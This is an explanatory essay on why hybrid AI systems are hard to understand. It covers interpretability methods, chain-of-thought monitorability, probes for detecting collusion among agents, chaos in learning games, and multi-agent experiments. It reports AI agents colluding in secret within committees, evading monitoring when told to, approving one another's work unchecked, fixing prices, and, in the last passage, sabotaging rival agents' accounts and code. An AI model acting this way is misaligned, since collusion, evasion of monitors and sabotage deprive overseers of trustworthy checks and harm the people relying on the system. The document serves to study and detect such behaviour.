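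Finally, colleagues say "I don't know", hesitate, or ask for help, and the people around them learn to read these signs. Dykstra holds that current AI systems write almost equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. This may not be true of later models, and an investigator can test it by giving the assistant a few hundred cases with known answers and comparing its stated confidence with how often it was right. People are also less candid than this contrast implies, since Dykstra admits that security work has often rewarded the appearance of certainty.

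Dykstra claims only that institutions have spent centuries building safeguards around delegating to people, not that such delegation is safe. Organisations could build similar safeguards for software, so these four differences don't rule out ever counting an assistant's work. But because of them, an investigator needs evidence that an assistant is reliable, whereas they might reasonably assume that a qualified colleague is.

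### Explanations that sound right

Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that a coherent explanation is poor evidence of understanding, because a language model can give one that has no connection to the process it describes. In each experiment, a model had ten rounds to improve something, and in every round it had to state a hypothesis and choose an action. An action counted as successful if the results improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

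The first task was to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine code. The model could see only indirect signs of what was happening inside the processor. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41% of the time. In one trial it proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else had caused the improvement.

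The second task was to adjust the training of a neural network, using 24 settings and direct measurements of the network's errors. The model's explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its actions succeeded only 60% of the time. It once correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but after its remedy the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Across the two tasks, the model could succeed at either explaining a system or changing it as intended while failing at the other.

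The evidence is limited. The study used only two tasks, which differed in more than how much the model could observe, and Chacón Sartori claims to have shown only that the pattern can occur, not that it is common. The measure of a correct explanation can count a coincidental match as correct, and it has an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points. The study assumed that the required answer format guaranteed coherence, so it did not measure coherence separately. It also tested what the model wrote about compilers and neural networks, so it does not show how accurately a model describes its own reasoning.

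Still, the compiler example suggests that an investigator can test an assistant's explanation instead of relying on how convincing it sounds. If fewer cache misses had made the program faster, the miss rate would have fallen, and anyone could check whether it had. If an assistant attributes a wrong launch date to a late message, the investigator can rerun the agents with the message sent earlier. An investigator who tests several explanations gains evidence of their own and learns what would have changed the result. One who only passes on the assistant's conclusion is in E's position in Hardwig's chain, and may know what happened without understanding it.

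### What an operator, an auditor and a scientist need

The standard of understanding should depend on what the person has to do. Dykstra makes a similar point and lists the different needs of operators, auditors and others, and six conditions that would make a partial understanding accountable.

An operator needs to know what the system is doing now, whether it is still within its authority, and how to stop it or undo what it has done. Someone in charge of a shop's pricing agents should notice an abnormal rise in prices while there is still time to act, and should already have tested whether switching to fixed prices stops it. They can look for the cause later. To do this, they must be able to predict the system's behavior over a short period and control it reliably, but they don't need to see inside the models. The system must also stay similar enough from week to week for their experience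 to remain useful, so frequent unannounced updates are a greater threat to operators than parts they can't interpret.

An auditor has to explain particular decisions after the event. They should be able to support each important claim with evidence that doesn't come solely from the agent under examination, and to state which questions the evidence leaves open. They don't need to predict what the system will do next. The fifth premise's requirement of a usable record is largely right for auditors. If nobody stored what an agent had read before it acted, even a team of excellent specialists may be unable to work out why it acted as it did, and running the system again would show only what could have happened.

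Dykstra's list doesn't include scientists, who need an explanation that holds for more than one system. They can simplify heavily, as Schelling did, if they say where the simplification stops working and test it on cases they didn't use to develop it. A scientist who thinks prices climb because sellers' programs copy one another should be able to predict, before running the test, how many programs would have to stop copying for prices to stop climbing.

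## How far the workings of a single model can be read

Anyone with enough computing power can run a published model on a sentence and record every number it computes but, like Beisbart's Susan, still may not understand the result. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They can now explain parts of what a model does but, as stated in the first premise, they cannot explain a whole model.

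### Why knowing every number is not enough

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token it reads or writes. Each layer of the network updates the list in turn, and the model uses the final version to score every token that could come next. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every text.

Researchers think that a model usually represents a *feature* of the text, such as whether it is in French, as a direction, meaning a pattern across many of the model's internal numbers. That would make the model harder to read than one in which each number stood for a single feature, which would only be tedious to read. A list of 5,000 numbers can hold only 5,000 directions at right angles to each other, but many more if the directions can overlap slightly. Representing more features than there are numbers is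 called *superposition*.

A toy model with a list of just two numbers can store three features:

- French text: (1, 0)
- computer code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- baseball: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, the features for French, code and baseball are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, we multiply the activation by the feature's arrow, number by number, add the results and count a negative total as zero. A French text produces (1, 0), which scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. The negative scores count as zero, so the reading is correct. A French text about computer code produces the sum of two arrows, (0.5, 0.87). This scores 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for baseball, so the reading identifies the right features but halves their strength. A French text about code and baseball produces (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the three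 features.

Such errors do little harm if the model's features rarely occur together, and most texts cover only a few subjects. But storing features this way makes the model hard to read. The first number doesn't stand for any single feature, because it is positive for French and negative for both of the others. Someone who sees (−0.5, 0.87) can't tell that the text contains code without the list of arrows, which training doesn't produce.

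This is a small example of what Humphreys called representational opacity, and better methods can reduce it because the arrows exist and can be found. Where the toy model loses information, as with (0, 0), its later layers can't recover it either, so a researcher who can't hasn't missed anything the model could use.

### Finding the features

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents that a product review is fake, they could record its activations on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine reviews, find the direction that best separates the two groups, and measure how far its activations on new reviews lie along that direction. Probes take little compute, and some can detect that a model is lying even when its words look honest.

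However, a probe can only be trained to detect something that someone thought to look for, and it may detect something else by accident. If the fake reviews were shorter, the probe may have learned to measure length. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that a probe learns whatever differs between the two groups, so its score can't show which difference it relies on. They cite a finding that probes for deception respond when a model is prompted to deceive, whether or not it then does so.

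A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a question in advance. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. If h is the activation, the d's are the directions and the f's are their strengths, which can't be negative, training makes

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the listed features fail to reproduce. The second discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a plausible label can still be wrong.

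The reconstruction error can hide something important. Suppose an autoencoder for the toy model has learned the arrows for French and code but has missed the one for baseball. A text about baseball produces (−0.5, −0.87). Adding any amount of French or code would make the reconstruction less accurate, so the autoencoder sets both strengths to zero. An auditor would see no active features, even though the model has represented the subject of the text. The error can be large in real models too. OpenAI reported in 2024 that replacing some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions reduced the model's performance to about that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

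A list of features also doesn't show how the model uses them. To study this, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draw *attribution graphs*. They replace parts of a model with a substitute that computes with features, run it on one prompt, and trace which features strengthened or weakened which others as it produced the answer. An article reproduced by Glama uses these graphs to study how a model decides whether the next word fits on the current line or belongs on a new one.

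An attribution graph comes closest to what most people would call an explanation, but it covers only one prompt, and the substitute model it relies on has reconstruction errors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who has to explain a particular purchase must work with the prompt that led to it, whether or not the method works on that prompt.

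### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, looks only for features that correspond to words instead of trying to list every feature. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate how a tiny change to an activation at a given layer would alter the scores of possible output tokens, both immediately and later in the text. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is specific to a single context. Applying the average to a new activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point.

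In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some middle layers and "seven" at later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

They also tested whether these words affect behaviour. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The lens therefore helps engineers change a model as well as explain it. An engineer who suspects that a shopping agent favours sponsored products could look for "sponsored"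 in the lens, suppress its direction and see whether the agent chooses differently.

The method may also help auditors find behaviour that a developer would want to know about. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens listed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can describe only part of an activation, accounting for at most 10% of its variance. The importance of that part isn't proportional to its share of the variance. According to Anthropic, a model still talked normally when researchers prevented it from using this part, but it lost its more complex reasoning. The more serious problem for an auditor is that a model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens. After a passage that called for an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers had asked the model to name the part of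 speech. So a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the idea played no part in a decision.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Their main results are about the company's own models, whose activations outsiders can't see. Outsiders can apply the method to published models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example, but an auditor studying a closed shopping agent needs its developer's help.

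### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the *chain of thought*, gives investigators a second way to study them. It is in ordinary language, so an operator who stores it can search it without special tools. It also has some connection to the model's computation, because a standard language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and a calculation too long for one pass has to continue through text that the model writes and then reads back.

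A model can do a short calculation without writing out the steps in its chain of thought, as Claude's arithmetic showed. It may also settle on an answer first and then write reasons that had no influence on that answer. Developers can unintentionally make this worse by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, because training may then change what it writes without changing its behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo.

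In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in *monitorability* with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's documentation, quoted by The Stack. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the findings come largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and its tests suggested that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but a company would have little reason to exaggerate a decrease in monitorability. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

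How developers design a model can also determine how much of its reasoning it has to write down. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a *looped* design. Such a design sends the text through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, which leaves more room for unwritten reasoning. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable. If such a standard could work, some of the opacity in future models will result from developers' decisions rather than from a limit on what anyone can know.

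### Questions that are hard for any computer

Better methods may close these gaps, unless the necessary calculations are too long for any computer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how long such calculations take for a simple type of neural network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A *circuit* is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. For example, a researcher might look for the smallest set of units that still gives the same answer to a particular input when the rest of the network is switched off.

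A network of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can try them all. That number alone doesn't make a problem hard, since computers sort long lists without trying every order, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such questions are *intractable*. A method that answered them quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large family of other problems. Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to solve those problems for more than fifty years, and most believe that none exists. Some of the questions are intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

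This limit applies to computers as well as to people, so it comes closer to essential opacity than Humphreys's argument does. But it concerns the worst case, so it means only that any fast method must fail on *some* networks. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is hard in the same sense, yet programs have solved it exactly for tens of thousands of cities. The theorems don't show whether the networks that engineers actually train have enough regular structure to make their circuits easy to find.

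An investigator may not need the smallest circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that some more modest questions are tractable. For instance, one can switch off units in a fixed order until the answer changes. The units still on just before the change give the original answer and include at least one that is necessary for it. Finding such a set among 300 units takes at most 300 tests, although the set may include many units that contribute nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

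### Reading several models at once

A hybrid system can contain many models, and agents could work together in ways that none of their messages reveals. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested whether the models' activations would reveal this cooperation. In the main part of their benchmark, NARCBench, four agents built on the same model discuss a case as a committee and vote for one of two options. In half the runs, two agents have secret instructions to bring about a particular result and a private channel for planning. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine and finance.

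The researchers trained a probe to distinguish colluders from honest agents, then combined its scores for the four agents into one group score. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0 give 2.0 − 0.1, or 1.9. A large difference suggests that two agents differ from the other two.

They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Having trained the probes on the committee discussions, they also tried them in other settings:

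| Setting | Score of the best method |
|---|---|
| Committee votes | 1.00 for all four models |
| Blackjack, with a card counter signalling to a partner in table talk | 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the model |
| Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review | 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model |
| The same six kinds of task with eight agents, one model | 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the number of colluders |
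| Agents approving each other's work without instructions to collude | 0.73 |

The blackjack result is impressive because the players invented their own codes, and models given the transcripts but no examples of such codes couldn't identify the colluding games. But the table shows the best of five methods, and someone monitoring a real system would have to choose one in advance. With the smallest model, one method scored 0.99 at blackjack and another scored 0.40.

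An operator also needs few false alarms. On the six other kinds of task, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations involved collusion, a monitor with those rates would catch 38 of them and raise 999 false alarms. The rates are uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3%.

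The last row of the table is the most relevant to agents in ordinary use, which may start to collude without any instruction. Two agents had to check each other's work but couldn't exchange enough information to do so, and sometimes approved it anyway. Only 2 of the 229 rounds that the researchers counted as collusive contained any written reasoning about colluding, so the transcripts were little help in detecting it. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and Rose and colleagues aren't sure whether the agents colluded or just judged badly.

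Mohsin and Rahman offer a likely reason for this drop. In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained as in NARCBench scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers, no better than chance. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from what the model read. Part of that fall may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. The score fell less on a second task and two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

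Activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. When Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same prompt and let each choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. When used to monitor committee discussions, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest runs. Reading the text alone would often not have helped, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote.

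Both studies used small groups, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may have hundreds or thousands of agents. Mohsin and Rahman's method ranks the agents by score, so it doesn't have to check every possible group of colluders. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 1,000 agents can form about 10³⁰¹. False alarms are harder to avoid. If each honest agent has an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious, at least one will look suspicious about 4% of the time in a group of four honest agents, and almost always in a group of 1,000. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more colluders.

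These methods also need the activations of every agent they check, which is an obstacle when different companies run the agents. A company that runs all the agents itself can record their activations, and so can anyone who runs published models. On Amazon's site, Meta could place a probe on Muse, and other developers on their own shopping agents, but Amazon sees only what the agents do on its pages. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so the developers would also have to agree on how to compare scores. Even then, the probes wouldn't cover the people who buy and sell there, or any behaviour that arises from the interaction without leaving a trace in any one agent.

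## Why knowing each agent may not tell you what the group will do

According to the second premise, even if the probes worked perfectly and an expert could read every agent in a group, the expert still couldn't work out what the group would do, because its members respond to one another. *Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that people don't find, and can't readily infer, by studying each member alone.

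*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it more strictly, as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its single components. The two pricing programs described earlier fit both definitions, but only until the expert learns how they are connected. A fairer test of the premise would therefore let the expert know the connections as well as the members. Mathematicians have found cases in which someone who knows both exactly still can't forecast very far ahead.

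### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by trial and error. Each player gradually chooses a move more often if it earns more than that player's average, and less often if it earns less. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be how often the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ the same for the second player. These frequencies follow the *replicator equations*, which biologists also use for competing species:

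dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ [(Bx)ᵢ − y·Bx]

A and B are the two players' tables of payoffs. (Ay)ᵢ is what move i earns on average against the second player's current mix of moves, and x·Ay is what the first player earns on average over all three moves. The table for the first player is:

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ε | −1 | 1 |
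| Paper | 1 | ε | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | ε |

A tie is worth ε to the first player and −ε to the second, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose that ties are worth nothing, the first player chooses each move a third of the time, and the second chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. Paper then earns the first player 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. Scissors earns −0.25, rock earns 0, and the average is 0. The first player's probability of choosing paper therefore starts to rise at a rate of ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.08 per unit of time. As paper becomes more common, scissors becomes profitable for the second player, which later makes rock profitable for the first, and the players keep responding to each other in this way.

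The chase is regular when ties are neutral, but it can become chaotic when a tie favours one player. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show sport and viewers think one broadcaster's sport is better, the tie favours that broadcaster.

Chaos means that two paths that start almost together move apart at an exponential rate, even though nothing in the rules is random. Sato and colleagues measured this rate for five starting points. Three gave chaotic paths when a tie was worth 0.25, and four did when it was worth 0.5. A regular path lies arbitrarily close to every chaotic one, so even a very good measurement may not show which kind the players are on. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) describes chaos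 in the ordinary game, where ties favour no one, when three players all learn from playing one another.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Let δ be the error in someone's measurement of the players' frequencies, and Δ the largest error that would still leave a forecast useful. On a chaotic path, a small error grows on average like δe^(λt), where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) equals Δ, so

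T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The largest exponent that Sato and colleagues found was 0.0616, with ties worth 0.5. If a forecast may be wrong by up to 0.1, for example by giving 30% for rock when the true figure is 40%, the horizons are:

| Error in the first measurement | Forecast horizon, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75 |
| 0.000001 | 187 |
| 0.000000001 | 299 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely multiplies Δ/δ by 1,000. Because ln 1,000 is about 6.9, this extends the forecast horizon by about 6.9/λ, here 112 units, however precise the measurement already was. Forecasting 750 units ahead, ten times the first horizon, would require measuring the frequencies to within 10⁻²¹.

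In practice, the length of the horizon depends on how fast the players learn. One unit of time is how long it takes a move that keeps earning one point more than the average to become about 2.7 times as common. If that takes an hour, the first horizon is about three days and the second just under eight. These are only typical values, since errors grow faster on some stretches of a path than on others.

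This supports the second premise better than the price spiral does, because the expert knows both players' rules and how the players interact. But the difficulty comes entirely from the initial error, which a company that runs both learners could avoid by copying every number exactly. It could then run the copy ahead of the original to see what will happen, provided that the copy receives the same inputs and does the same arithmetic. It couldn't do this if one of the players were a person or another company's program, so the horizon is a more serious limit for hybrid systems than for programs under one owner.

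Chaos also doesn't prevent an expert from passing the other two tests of understanding. Anyone with the equations can explain why the first player moved towards paper, and can make the chase regular by making ties neutral. Even an outsider may be able to work out the equations. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reconstructed the chaotic game, with ties worth 0.25, from a little data. The reconstruction's overall pattern of paths was almost indistinguishable from the original.

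### Games with more moves and more players

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) tested whether rock-paper-scissors with uneven ties is a rare exception by generating games at random, with two players and many possible moves. Sometimes the players settled on the only stable pair of strategies. Sometimes there were a huge number of stable pairs they could settle on. In the remaining cases, they never settled and their learning was chaotic.

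The players in these games keep a score Qᵢ for each move and update it at every step:

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + what move i would have earned on average.

The agents choose move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ), where Qᵢ is the move's score. A large β makes them strongly prefer the move with the highest score. The rate at which they forget is α. A payoff from ten steps ago keeps 35% of its original weight if α is 0.1 and 90% if α is 0.01.

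In an earlier version of the paper, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated games with 50 possible moves and mapped the conditions under which each kind of behaviour occurs. Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. It tended to be chaotic when players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. An expert who knows how the players learn and how closely their interests conflict can therefore often predict whether the game will settle, without being able to predict the moves.

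The chaos in these games is also harder to forecast than the chaos in rock-paper-scissors. An observer can sometimes forecast a system without knowing its rules by finding a past moment that resembles the present and checking what happened next. This works if the system varies in only a few independent ways. If it varies in three, each divided into ten bands, there are 1,000 combinations, and a long record may cover most of them. If it varies in 20, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and close matches almost never occur. Galla and Farmer found chaos that varied in so many independent ways that they regarded the players' behaviour as effectively random.

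Adding players makes learning even less likely to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) calculated that in complicated random games, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. But payoffs in a real market aren't random. A seller who lowers a price usually sells more, and most sellers' payoffs follow the same pattern. So these results are a reason to expect chaos in large groups of learners, but they don't show what proportion of real markets are chaotic.

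*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) examines whether there could be a general theory of what learners do in games. It studies *matrix games*, which are games that a finite table of payoffs describes completely, such as rock-paper-scissors. The paper proves that replicator learners in these games can approximate almost any system that moves according to smooth equations within a bounded region. However small the permitted error and however long the chosen period, there is a matrix game in which the learners follow a smoothly transformed copy of that system to within that error for that period.

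Their example is a system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These three equations produce the butterfly-shaped pattern that many people associate with chaos. Andrade and colleagues built a game with 11 moves whose learners reproduce the pattern exactly. Over time, the learners' average payoff still becomes at least as good as that of the single strategy that would have been best in hindsight. A developer could therefore test an agent against this standard, find nothing wrong and know almost nothing about what will happen from day to day when it plays against others.

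Andrade and colleagues conclude that a general understanding of such learning is almost certainly out of reach. Their result is about all games taken together, like the proofs that some circuits are hard to find. For almost any behaviour one can describe, some table of payoffs leads to it. But an expert usually deals with one particular table, and learning from that one may be simple. Andrade and colleagues also suggest that engineers should focus more on designing the game, since no learning algorithm will behave well in every game.

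### Chaos and computational irreducibility

People sometimes call all of this *computational irreducibility*, an idea of the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. Chaos is a different obstacle, because it comes from measurement errors and remains even if there is a shortcut.

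Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The result after n steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number, so it can be calculated without working through each step. But any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so someone who knows that number to within a millionth has no useful forecast after about 20 steps.

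Even when the starting pattern in the Game of Life is known exactly, there is no known general way to find a later pattern except by running the rules. It is much harder to prove that no shortcut exists. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling a question of this kind about an even simpler system of cells.

Neither the chaos results nor the matrix-game theorem proves that a group of AI agents is computationally irreducible. Even if a group were irreducible, its operator could still find out what it would do by running a copy, though that might be slow and expensive.

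### When averages are easier to predict

Many questions about groups of agents can be answered without predicting each step. A meteorologist who can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now can still safely say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, in the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, every path has the same long-run average payoff as if both players chose each move a third of the time. If ties are worth 0.5 to the first player, we can calculate that this player earns about 0.17 per game on average without following the path.

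Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved a similar result for a very large population choosing repeatedly between two options, such as two roads. The delay on each road rises in proportion to the number of people on it. For example, suppose the delay on road 1 is 0.7 times the share of drivers who take it, and the delay on road 2 is 0.3 times the share who take road 2. The delays are equal, at 0.21, when 30% of drivers take road 1. Different types of drivers have different starting habits and learning speeds.

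If all the drivers learn slowly, traffic settles at the 30% level. If they all learn fast enough, it becomes chaotic, but the share on road 1 still averages 30% over time. Each round, the odds that a driver of a given type takes road 1 are multiplied by

e^(−a(s − 0.3)),

where s is the share of all drivers who took it and a is that type's speed of learning. If s averaged 31% for long enough, the odds would fall towards zero for every type. Almost nobody would then take road 1, so s couldn't average 31%. The same argument rules out an average of 29%. Bielawski and colleagues also simulated 999 types of driver, whose individual behaviour looked erratic, and the average costs converged quickly.

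Chaotic traffic can slow drivers down even when its average is stable. Suppose the share on road 1 alternates between 10% and 50%. The share still averages 30%, but the average travel time per driver is 0.25 instead of 0.21, which is 19% higher, because each road is slowest when the most drivers are on it. The result also applies only to total traffic, not to each type of driver, so an expert who could predict the average traffic on road 1 might still be unable to predict how often one company's drivers would take it.

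Averages are useful only under certain conditions. Something has to push the system back when it strays, as congestion does. Nothing pushes back on the two pricing programs, so their prices rise forever and have no long-run average. The rules must also stay the same for long enough, which a model update can prevent. And the question must be about an average. The average of a million purchases does little to help an auditor explain one of them, and an operator who fears a sudden crash needs to know about extremes. In the chaotic games that Galla and Farmer studied, payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, so a long calm record would be poor evidence that no burst was about to happen.

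Designers can sometimes make a group easier to predict by slowing its learning, as in the example of the roads, shortening its memory, or even introducing mistakes. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added mistakes to several models of learning and found that they can suppress chaos and lead players to a stable result, though the same equations can also produce chaos. These methods require someone with authority over the learners. A company can set the learning speed of its own agents, but an online shop can't set it for its sellers' programs. The shop could limit how far a price may move in a day, which might have a similar effect, but it would have to test this because the proof about roads doesn't cover prices.

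Groups of people can be predictable too. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports that groups who played the game repeatedly in a laboratory kept cycling through the moves. A model of how individuals responded to the previous round accounted for the size of the effect without any adjustable parameters, so knowing how the members behaved and how they were paired was enough to explain what the group did.

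### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Agents built on language models don't follow the replicator equations, so the mathematics can't show how they will behave together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments comparing groups of agents with single agents or with other groups. The experiments mostly used copies of one Claude model, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more.

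In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They all received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. A group built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

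The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3 for the independent agents. Cooperation may have helped less than this suggests, because roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core directories in which the independent agents had to search. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable when it counted only flaws inside those directories. The methods differed more clearly in which flaws they found, since only 12 were on both lists. The agents in the group had built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but their prompts were identical, so nobody could have learned these specialities by reading the prompt. Still, the group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so a short trial would have given a fair estimate of the total.

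The agents in this search didn't depend on one another's work. In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game together and had to combine their changes to the same code. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, with a steep drop for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The groups of 80 agents built on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them open. A developer would not have seen this problem by watching one agent write good code, but might have by comparing groups of 10 and 20.

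Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, and told each one to maximise its own profit. When the agents could send private messages, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The collusion was emergent in the sense that a single seller cannot collude, but it was fairly predictable, since much simpler pricing programs had already done the same in simulations.

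Using copies of one model can even make a group easier to predict. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. But a habit that is harmless in one agent can overload a shared resource when every agent has it. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An engineer who had seen one agent do this could have predicted the overload by multiplying by the number of agents.

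A different experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted for one. For example, suppose all four agents know three facts in favour of house A, and each also knows a different, more important fact in favour of house B. They will choose A if they discuss only the shared facts, but B if each agent contributes its own fact and the others take it seriously. Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each model. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

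When Anthropic gave one agent all the facts, the agent was right nearly every time, whichever model it used. So the single-agent test could not have shown which model would work well in a group. A psychologist might still have expected the groups' failure, because groups of people also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. But researchers had to run the groups to measure how large the failure was.

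In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible tasks. Each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model. With every model, the agents soon treated the others as deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage their work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised code to look like another agent's.

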